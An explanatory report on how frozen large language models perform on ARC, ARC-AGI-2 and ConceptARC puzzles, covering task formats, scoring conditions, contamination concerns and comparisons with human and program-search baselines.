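# Frozen large language models on ARC-style pattern tasks, and what their failures show about abstraction

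## ARC tasks and what a frozen model is

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that test how well a person or computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published it alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark.

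Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did badly on these puzzles for years. Some researchers took the failures as evidence that the models recognise patterns from their training but do not form abstractions, meaning general rules that carry over from a few cases to new ones. Newer results complicate that reading. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how robustly models acquire the skills that ARC tests, reports that by September 2026 models trained to reason at length had nearly saturated the original set. How much the old failures or the recent successes show about abstraction depends on what the puzzles require and what information a model has when it answers.

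### The task format

An ARC task consists of demonstrations and test inputs. Each demonstration is an input grid with its output grid, and each test input is a grid whose output the solver must produce. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that tasks usually have two to five demonstrations. Most tasks have a single test input. Of the candidate tasks they tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor in the same format, 68% had one test input and 29% had two.

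A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1×1 to 30×30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Black is usually the background. The output grid can differ in size from the input, so the solver has to get both its dimensions and its contents right. Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks by hand, published 800 and held back 200. In this report, "ARC" without a number means this original set, which became known as ARC-AGI-1 after its successors appeared.

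An ARC answer counts only if its size is right and every cell has the right colour, so a grid with one wrong cell scores the same as a blank one. Occasional errors matter more on large grids. A solver that knew the rule and wrote each cell of a 30×30 grid correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole grid right only about 41% of the time. A low ARC score can therefore come from errors in writing out the grid as well as from failure to find the rule.

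### Core knowledge, and why there are no words

Solving a puzzle without instructions still requires some prior knowledge. Chollet based his assumptions about that knowledge on the theory of core knowledge, developed by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, which holds that people are born with, or acquire very early, a few basic systems for making sense of the world. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), which introduced a set of simpler ARC-style tasks, lists four such systems, covering objects, small numbers, basic geometry and topology, and agents that act to achieve goals.

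In a grid, these become fairly concrete abilities. Knowledge of objects lets a solver see adjacent or same-coloured cells as one thing (object cohesion), treat that thing as whole when another partly covers it, and expect it to stop when it bumps into something. Number means counting, comparing and sorting small quantities. Geometry and topology include lines, symmetries, rotations, and the difference between inside and outside. Sources disagree about whether ARC also assumes knowledge of agents. Moskvichev and colleagues say it assumes only the other three systems, but Chollet's own list includes goal-directedness, because people readily see some pairs of grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as finding a path through a maze.

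Chollet left out language and every other kind of learned symbol, partly for fairness. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains, a puzzle in written English would handicap any person who does not know English and any AI system without extensive training on text. Another reason is that if a test rewards knowledge, a developer can raise the score by supplying more knowledge, and the score then reflects that knowledge more than any ability to cope with something new. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, add that a language model may succeed on verbal problems through "approximate retrieval" of similar passages from its training, and a puzzle without words gives it less to retrieve.

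ARC's exclusion of learned symbols does not fully hold for a text-only model. Such a model cannot take colours as input, so experimenters replace each colour with a numeral. Numerals are learned symbols with an order and an arithmetic, which ARC's colours were not meant to have.

### A small task worked by hand

An example task uses four-by-four grids, each black except for one coloured shape. In the first demonstration, the input has a blue corner piece, with one cell in the second column of the top row and two cells in the second and third columns of the row below. The output has the same piece one row lower. In the second demonstration, a red bar two cells wide is at the right-hand end of the second row in the input and at the right-hand end of the third row in the output. The test input has a two-by-two green square in the middle of the grid.

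The two demonstrations differ in colour and shape, so the rule probably does not depend on either. Neither shape ends up on the bottom row, which rules out "drop the shape to the floor". Both shapes move down one row, so the green square should move to the third and fourth rows and stay in the same columns.

A model would receive the same task as digits. With the usual ARC code, in which 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green, it looks like this:

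```
Example 1
Input:
0100
0110
0000
0000
Output:
0000
0100
0110
0000

Example 2
Input:
0000
0022
0000
0000
Output:
0000
0000
0022
0000

Test input:
0000
0330
0330
0000
```

The line breaks make this look like a grid to a human reader, but a language model takes in text as a single sequence. Without line breaks, the test input is 0000033003300000 and the right answer is 0000000003300330. Moving the shape down one row means moving its digits four places to the right, or ten places in a grid ten cells wide. A solver can also get the answer without any notion of a shape, by deleting the last line of digits and adding a line of zeros at the top. On this task, both methods give the same grid, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the solver used.

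### How a model receives and answers a task

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. For ARC, it normally contains a short instruction, the demonstrations and the test input. Some experimenters also include a complete solved task as an illustration. They call this one-shot prompting, and they call prompting without it zero-shot. A zero-shot ARC prompt still contains the task's own demonstrations.

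A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that may be a single character, part of a word or several digits, and it produces its answer one token at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At zero, the model takes the token it rates most probable. At higher settings it sometimes takes another, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, ran all their reasoning models at 1.0 because the interfaces for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 allowed no other setting. They gave each model the same 48 test inputs three times. o3 was right every time or wrong every time on 81% of the inputs, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.

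Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Users first obtained it by asking for it in the prompt, a technique from 2022. Developers train reasoning models to produce it, whereas base models answer directly. The amount varies widely. For one ARC task, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 96 tokens of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Gemini 3 Deep Think.

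Because answers vary, scores depend on how many attempts are allowed. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts is exactly right. A solver with a 60% chance on each independent attempt would score 60% under pass@1, 84% under pass@2 and about 94% under pass@3, so scores at different values of k are not directly comparable. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed both people and machines three attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules for 2026 allow two, and Beger and colleagues report results for one. Attempts are also not always independent. When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, Mitchell and colleagues asked it for a different one, up to three guesses in all, so each new request implied that the previous guess was wrong.

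### What makes a model frozen

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the large set of numbers that determines how it responds to text. A frozen model has weights that do not change for the task. It learns about a puzzle only from the prompt, and nothing from one puzzle carries over to the next. Beger and colleagues, for instance, sent every task as a separate request with no earlier context.

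Chollet concludes from this that language models fail on ARC "because they're basically frozen at inference time" (quoted in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*), that is, while they are answering, and so learn nothing. The definition does not require that view. A model can use demonstrations in its prompt without any change to its weights, and *PotARCin* counts the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill, without mentioning weights. The experiments have to test whether a frozen model acquires a rule in this way.

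Fine-tuning on ARC-like puzzles means training an existing model further before the test. A developer may adjust the weights using the public tasks or millions of synthetic ones. If the developer then leaves the weights unchanged, the model is again frozen while it answers, although it is no longer the general-purpose model it was.

Test-time training alters the weights during the test. In the example above, the system would vary the blue and red demonstrations to make a larger set of practice pairs, then train on those pairs before attempting the green square. The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions worked this way, so they were not frozen models. CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that Chollet and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, does all of its training at test time. For each puzzle, a network of only 76,000 weights starts from random values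 and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. The method solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

Systems in which a model writes programs are harder to classify. Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* explains one by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which GPT-4o generates many Python programs for each task and then revises them. For the small task above, one program might shift every row down by one. The computer runs it on the blue and red inputs, and if the outputs match the demonstrations, the program is worth applying to the green square. GPT-4o's weights stay fixed, so the model is frozen, but the system can check its guesses exactly against the demonstrations, which a model with only a prompt cannot do. The system's score therefore depends on both the model and the checking loop. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini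 3 Pro that raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

A model that uses chain of thought is still frozen, because the chain of thought is only more text for it to read and its weights don't change. Chollet and colleagues (2025) group chain of thought with program search and test-time training as "test-time adaptation", since in all three the system does extra work on the particular task.

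### A frozen model that has practised

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, on 100 unpublished tasks. The preview solved 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, roughly 300 tasks.

This model is frozen by the definition, because the test tasks had no effect on its weights and it first encountered each one in a prompt. Its training was also within the rules, since the public training set exists to show solvers the format and the core knowledge they will need. Still, a model that has practised on hundreds of such puzzles is in a different position from one that has never been prepared for them, and the term "frozen" covers both. The higher score required selecting an answer from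 1,024 samples, so it describes the model together with a selection procedure, much as Greenblatt's does.

How much the practice helped is unknown, because the foundation had no version of the preview without it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 offers only a partial comparison. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, and at its medium setting the model solved 53% of the same kind of hidden task. But ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it was a different model from the preview, with less computing power for each answer and extra tuning for use in products. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between the two models' scores.

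It is also hard to establish that a model was not trained on ARC. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and ARC Prize thinks even the released o3 probably had some indirect exposure to them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can ask a model to invent new ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the practice set has millions of puzzles and covers most of what a hidden test could contain. ARC Prize believes that the leading reasoning models have had dense exposure of this sort, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a grid of bare integers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the ARC colours, and the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code.

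That is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but much weaker evidence of a deliberate practice loop, because the colour code appears wherever people discuss ARC in public. Chollet and colleagues concede in their 2026 report that they cannot say how much the exposure adds to scores. In response, the foundation now wants hidden tasks that differ in kind from any public ones, so that practice on the public tasks helps less.

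## Scores on ARC from GPT-3.5 to the end of 2026

In 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, solved about 5% of a hidden set of 100 ARC tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the original ARC's hidden set and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2's. Both models had frozen weights while they answered. Most of the gain came from December 2024 onwards, after developers had begun training models to reason at length. The scores in between come from different task sets and testing conditions, which explains some of the apparent jumps and setbacks.

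### Why scores from different task sets don't compare directly

ARC Prize divides each benchmark into four sets of tasks. In the original ARC, the public training and public evaluation sets have 400 tasks each. The 200 tasks that Chollet held back form a semi-private set and a private set of 100 each. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 tasks in each of the other three sets, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a study of training open models for that benchmark.

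The sets differ in difficulty. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, called the two public sets ARC-Easy and ARC-Hard. The hidden tasks of the original ARC are harder still. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize expects a system to do better on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones, and it accepts a gap of up to ten percentage points when it checks an outside submission. For ARC-AGI-2, which it calibrated more closely, it accepts only three points. In results the foundation published in September 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on the public evaluation set and 14% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%.

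The task sets also differ in who may have seen them. Developers can train on the public tasks, deliberately or by accident. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set by sending the tasks to the developer's servers. It requires the developer not to keep the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. One sign of leakage it watches for is a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores. This check works less well once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, because the gap then shrinks whether or not tasks have leaked. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which decides ARC Prize's yearly competition.

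The remaining difference is the testing conditions. ARC Prize gives a commercial model each task in a prompt, and the model returns an answer grid but cannot run code or search the web. The foundation runs the set once and spends at most $10,000. On a set of 100 tasks, a score around 50% has a standard error of about five points, so a gap of a few points between two models scoring near that level means little.

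A competition entry, by contrast, has at most 12 hours to complete both the semi-private and private sets, running on four modest graphics processors without internet access. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, can write about 62,000 tokens per test input under those limits. That is enough for one long attempt at every input but not a second of the same length, although the rules permit two answers.

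The names of the sets also cause some confusion. Kaggle, the website that hosts the competition, shows a "public leaderboard" during the contest that is scored on the semi-private tasks. NVIDIA announced its team's winning 2025 score of 24.03% as a public-leaderboard result, but ARC Prize (2025) lists the same figure as the private score.

### Early results

The first tests of large language models on ARC date from 2023 and early 2024. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA families. They converted each grid to text with their own encoding, added altered versions of the tasks, and counted a task as solved if any of three guesses was exactly right. They did no training on ARC, so they could test on both public sets. Only the largest models solved an appreciable number of tasks.

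The best ARC solver at that time used no machine learning. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes under the name Icecuber, had written 142 functions that operate on grids, and his program tried combinations of them until the results matched the demonstrations. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that the language models, despite their low totals, solved a different set of tasks from such solvers, so combining the two did better than either alone.

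In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models on a text version of ARC and several other tests of abstract reasoning. The models scored poorly, and prompting techniques that help on ordinary language tasks made little difference. Mitchell and colleagues described 10 to 12% as typical for ARC tasks in a plain text prompt. Scores were higher on simpler tasks. For example, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 50 simple tasks that Xu and colleagues (2023) selected.

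These studies used different tasks, prompts and numbers of guesses, so their figures don't give a precise ranking of the models, but in all of them the frozen models of that period failed most ARC tasks. In ARC Prize's later tests on the semi-private set, Icecuber's 2020 program solved 17.0% of the tasks, more than three times GPT-4o's score.

By November 2024, systems that trained on each puzzle were well ahead of frozen models. During the foundation's first competition, which ended that month, the best score on the original ARC rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). It was then reasonable to think that a system had to change its weights for each task to do well.

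### How well people do

Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Flexible*, gave people three attempts at each of 40 tasks from the public training set, and the average participant solved about 84%. LeGris and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of all 800 public tasks. People averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the evaluation set, again with three attempts at each task.

Human scores in the larger study fell by 12 points between the two sets, so a human average depends heavily on the tasks used. Model scores are usually compared with human averages of 76% for the original ARC and 60% for ARC-AGI-2, as in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The 76% matches the average that LeGris and colleagues found on the easier training set. If it comes from there, it is too high a baseline for a model's score on the hidden tasks, which are harder.

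Some comparisons give people 100% instead. According to the survey, this means that each task was solved by at least one person, which is a much weaker claim than saying that people usually solve the tasks. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is also partly a result of how the tasks were selected. Chollet and colleagues report that the test designers gave each candidate task to between two and ten people and dropped from the evaluation sets any that fewer than two solved. So a model that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 does better than the average participant, but worse than a group whose members could pool their answers.

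### From o1 to o3

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists base models separately from reasoning systems, which the foundation often tests at several levels of effort. The first comparison of the two kinds came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It solved 18% of the semi-private tasks, far more than the 5% for OpenAI's base model GPT-4o but only slightly more than the 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best base model at the time. On the public evaluation set, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 21%.

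On 20 December 2024, two weeks after announcing the competition winners, ARC Prize published o3-preview's scores of 75.7% and 87.5%. The model had the advantage of training on public tasks and drawing many samples per puzzle, but no other frozen model had come close to these scores. It also beat every system that trained its weights on the test puzzles. The result showed that a system could solve most ARC tasks without changing its weights during the test.

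Chollet called the result a breakthrough but wrote that ARC is not "an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that o3 is not AGI, gives one reason. Each ARC task has a single correct solution and supplies everything needed to find it, so a solver can succeed without exploring.

The models that OpenAI and others released over the following months scored much lower. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues listed semi-private scores of 53.0% for the released o3, 41.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 34.5% for o3-mini and 23.3% for o1-pro. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2% when allowed about 8,000 tokens for reasoning. The scores of these reasoning models thus ranged from barely above Icecuber's to three times as high.

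### The setback on ARC-AGI-2 and the recovery

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and almost all of the same models failed on it. The released o3 scored 3.0%, down from 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise, because a system can solve a few tasks through chance patterns or crude rules.

The drop was not limited to frozen models. The ARChitects, a 2024 competition team whose system trained on each puzzle, fell from 56.0% to 2.5%, and Icecuber's program fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. People's scores also fell, though far less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes part of the general drop to rules that combine more than two or three steps, since the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. That explanation fits the search programs best, and it is less clear how far it applies to a language model that never explicitly searches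 through combinations.

Frozen models then recovered within about a year. In December 2025, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2%. In the verified results that ARC Prize had published by late November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored highest with 95.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 with 95.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 94.2% each. The gap between first and second is about one task out of 120, too small for a single run to show which model is better.

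The survey found in March 2026 that every system it compared did clearly worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC, usually by a factor of 2.5 to three. This is no longer true of the strongest models. GPT-6.2 scores less than three points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC. Smaller models still do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on ARC and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% and 1.9% in October.

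The original ARC no longer separates the leading models. Between June and November 2026, ten entries on ARC Prize's list scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. On 100 tasks, that is a loss of one and a half tasks, which is possible because a task with two test inputs can earn partial credit. The ten systems came from three companies, and their identical scores suggest that they miss the same puzzles. Those puzzles may be unusually hard, or they may allow an interpretation that the answer key does not accept.

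It is still unclear how much of the rise comes from training on similar puzzles, because the foundation's testing policy does not control what developers put in their training data. The semi-private tasks have also passed through many companies' servers.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition is a check on leakage because it scores entries offline on tasks that commercial developers have never received. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, ARC Prize's target for its grand prize.

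Chen's system ran on the same limited hardware as every other entry and still came within five points of GPT-6.2, which is good evidence that the high ARC-AGI-2 scores do not depend on leaked test tasks.

The competition results are weaker evidence about frozen models, since the rules allow entrants to train on the test puzzles during the timed run. NVIDIA's team, which won in 2025, fine-tuned a model of about four billion weights and then trained it further during the test. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions of 2026 are open source, and attributes the field's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". That phrase can describe both frozen and unfrozen systems, so it does not establish which kind Chen's was.

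Simon Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), is the clearest case of a frozen system among the top-ranked entries. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit the competition's four processors. Several copies of the model work separately on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, writing and testing programs, and another pass inspects their solutions and revises the answers. One version starts with weights that Frieder had improved before the test by reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

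Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks, so this score doesn't show where the entry finished on the private set. The result is still evidence that a system can pass 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks with little hardware and, judging by Frieder's description, without training on them. Like Greenblatt's earlier system, Frieder's system combines a frozen model with a way of checking guesses.

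The table collects the main results for the two grid benchmarks. A dash means that the row's source gives no score for that benchmark.

| Solver | Date | Task set | Attempts | ARC | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average (Johnson and colleagues) | 2021 | 40 public training tasks | 3 | 84% | – |
| People, average (LeGris and colleagues) | 2025 | Public evaluation | 3 | 64% | – |
| Icecuber, program search | 2020 | Semi-private | 2 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
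| GPT-4o, base model | 2024 | Semi-private | 2 | 5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, base model | 2024 | Semi-private | 2 | 14% | – |
| o1-preview, reasoning model | September 2024 | Semi-private | 2 | 18% | – |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per task | December 2024 | Semi-private | 2 | 75.7% | – |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per task | December 2024 | Semi-private | 2 | 87.5% | – |
| o3 as released, medium setting | May 2025 | Semi-private | 2 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
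| NVIDIA's team, trained during the test | November 2025 | Private | 2 | – | 24.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Semi-private | 2 | – | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Semi-private | 2 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Semi-private | 2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Yi-Chia Chen's system | December 2026 | Private | 2 | – | 91.25% |

### ARC-AGI-3 and test settings

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the single puzzle with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so a solver must explore to find the rules and the goal. A game takes many exchanges, and the score depends heavily on what the software around the model, known as the harness, preserves from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry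 forward. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found the same effect in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness had been discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and its oldest messages once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). With another harness, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model scored 85.1% on the 25 public games. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal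 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, while GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 100% with its adapter. None of these changes altered a model's weights, so a frozen model's low score on a long task may reflect what the harness preserved. ARC and ARC-AGI-2 avoid this problem because the whole puzzle fits in one prompt.

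## People, GPT-4 and GPT-4V on ConceptARC

A total score on ARC combines hundreds of unrelated puzzles, so it shows little about which concepts a solver has or how broadly it can apply them. A program that solves one counting puzzle may be able to count, or it may have found the answer another way. ConceptARC, the 2023 benchmark by Moskvichev and colleagues, groups easy ARC-style puzzles by concept to distinguish these cases. Researchers have used it to compare people with GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

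In 2023, people solved 91% of the ConceptARC puzzles and GPT-4 solved at best 33%. Models have since become much better at the text version, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than people on first attempts. Models of o3's generation still did badly when given the puzzles as pictures, which is how people see them.

### Testing a concept instead of a puzzle

ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, each central to some of Chollet's published tasks. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, sort them into two kinds. Eight pick out objects or places, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The other eight are operations, such as counting, copying or extending a line to a boundary.

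For each concept, Moskvichev and colleagues made ten tasks by hand, each with three test inputs, for a total of 30 test inputs per concept and 480 in all. Later papers often count every test input as a task, so "160 tasks" and "480 tasks" can refer to the same benchmark.

Tasks for the same concept can vary widely, as three tasks about sameness show. In one, the output keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid into two parts, and the output contains both parts if they are identical and only the left one if they differ. A program that compares shapes cell by cell could solve the shape task and fail the direction task. The grey line task requires comparing whole regions and using the result to decide what to do next. A solver that gets all three right probably has a notion of sameness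 that isn't tied to one kind of thing.

Moskvichev and colleagues score solvers by concept. They argue that high accuracy across a concept's ten tasks is strong evidence of a general grasp of the concept, because a shortcut that works on one task is unlikely to work on most of the others. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a solver that grasps the concept can still misread the grids or make mistakes in writing out the answers.

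The ConceptARC tasks are easy for people by design, because many of the original ARC tasks are hard even for people, and a benchmark on which every machine scores close to zero can hide real progress. Moskvichev and colleagues also made three "minimal" tasks for each concept, the simplest they could think of. These 48 tasks are separate from the 480 test inputs.

ConceptARC has some flaws. A few test inputs have more than one reasonable answer. In a few others, the right answer is an exact copy of the test input, which a program can produce without understanding anything. Beger and colleagues found a misplaced cell in a demonstration for one of the "order" tasks, but leaving that task out changed model scores by only about half a point.

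Ten tasks per concept is also a small number. Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that anyone could produce varied tasks automatically without a system that already understood the concept. Mondorf and colleagues have now built a generator, but it relies on people's understanding of the concepts. The researchers wrote small programs that lay out the grid, select objects and act on them, and the generator combines these programs to fit a given concept. For example, it might place red markers in and around a hollow rectangle, select the markers inside it and recolour them green. The researchers had to correct 6.2% of the generated tasks. An independent annotator then matched each task to one of the 16 concepts and chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

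The resulting 1,600 new tasks have ten test inputs each, which allows a stricter test of whether a solver has the rule. Of the openly available models that Mondorf and colleagues tested on them, the best was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model has found the rule. If its errors had fallen at random across the test inputs, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of the tasks. It therefore seems to have had a reliable rule for some tasks and a partial or unreliable one for many others.

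The reasoning models in that study averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have seen the original ones in training, which Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out because those tasks have been public since 2023. The same doubt applies to every recent score on the original benchmark, but hardly to GPT-4's scores from 2023.

### How people did

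Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short paid jobs. Most participants worked on 17 puzzles in a session of about 45 minutes. The first two were for practice and allowed unlimited attempts. Three of the others were minimal tasks, which the researchers used as attention checks and left out of the main results.

Participants saw the grids as coloured pictures and built their answers on screen. They had three attempts at each test input, and after a correct answer they had to explain their solution in words. Nobody saw more than one test input from the same task.

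The researchers then removed 67 people from the data. Fifty-five, all from Mechanical Turk, had written empty or meaningless explanations, such as "Nice", and another 12 had failed at least two of the minimal tasks. Some strictness was reasonable, because pretending to fail a puzzle was always quicker than solving it, so participants who wanted only the payment had no reason to try.

The remaining 415 people solved 91% of the test inputs. This figure is the average of the success rates for the individual inputs. People did best on "clean up" (97%), in which the solver removes noise from a pattern, and worst on "order" (83%). Typically only 8 to 14 people attempted each input, so the success rate for a single input is rough, but the overall average is based on several thousand answers.

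Many wrong answers were near misses. In one "copy" task, a participant put the copy in the right place but deleted the original. In a task about extending a line to the boundary, a participant drew the extension correctly but also filled in the object it started from. Other participants made the output grid one row too large or small, or gave up and submitted a blank grid. Exact scoring counts all of these as wrong, so it understates how often people had found the rule.

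### The 2020 competition winner

The best machine solver in the 2023 comparison was Icecuber, a program by Johan Sokrates Wind that won the 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle. It searches over 142 hand-written grid operations. One splits a grid into a background and its connected objects, and others rotate or reflect a grid or extract the object with the most coloured cells. The program also makes extra demonstrations by flipping the grids and swapping their colours.

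Icecuber solved 52% of ConceptARC, while the runner-up in the ARC competition averaged only about 28%. The two programs had scored almost the same on the competition's harder hidden tasks, with 21% and 19%, so the difference between them became clear only on the easier benchmark.

Icecuber's results by concept ranged from 77% on "extend to boundary" to 23% on "copy", on which people scored 94%. This range probably reflects the program's list of operations more than any general ability. Wind built the concepts of object, symmetry and size into the program, and it does well where his operations fit the concept being tested. Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that even a much longer list would bring such a search close to human performance. Still, the program solved about half of ConceptARC with no training on language or images, so a score of that size doesn't require human-like concepts.

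### GPT-4 with the puzzles as text

Moskvichev and colleagues gave GPT-4 each puzzle as rows of digits, with little explanation of what kind of puzzle it was. GPT-4 solved 19% of the test inputs at a temperature of zero and 25% at 0.5. The difference may come from the rule allowing three guesses, since a model at temperature zero tends to repeat its first answer. All of GPT-4's wrong answers were proper grids, so formatting errors did not cause its failures.

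Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the bare prompt had not given GPT-4 enough information, so in November 2023 they repeated the test with a fuller one. They explained that the digits represented a visual grid, that 0 meant an empty cell, and that a single rule connected each input with its output. They listed ideas that might be relevant, including counting, sorting by size, symmetry, containment and copying. They also included a complete solved puzzle, in which a shape moves one cell to the right.

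GPT-4 now solved 33% of the test inputs at both temperatures, a large improvement that still left it well behind Icecuber and further behind people. The table gives the percentage of test inputs solved for each concept. The GPT-4 figures are from the runs at a temperature of zero, and the column for people's first attempts comes from Beger and colleagues' later analysis of the human data.

| Concept | People, three attempts | People, first attempt | Icecuber | GPT-4, bare prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
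|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 90 | 69 | 70 | 23 | 50 |
| Center | 94 | 84 | 50 | 33 | 37 |
| Clean up | 97 | 89 | 50 | 20 | 43 |
| Complete shape | 85 | 71 | 47 | 23 | 47 |
| Copy | 94 | 78 | 23 | 23 | 37 |
| Count | 88 | 61 | 60 | 13 | 27 |
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 81 | 77 | 7 | 20 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 67 | 43 | 3 | 13 |
| Filled and not filled | 96 | 82 | 73 | 17 | 27 |
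| Horizontal and vertical | 91 | 68 | 43 | 27 | 33 |
| Inside and outside | 91 | 68 | 57 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to boundary | 91 | 76 | 37 | 20 | 23 |
| Order | 83 | 60 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Same and different | 88 | 68 | 53 | 17 | 23 |
| Top and bottom, 2D | 95 | 79 | 60 | 23 | 60 |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 93 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All concepts | 91 | 73 | 52 | 19 | 33 |

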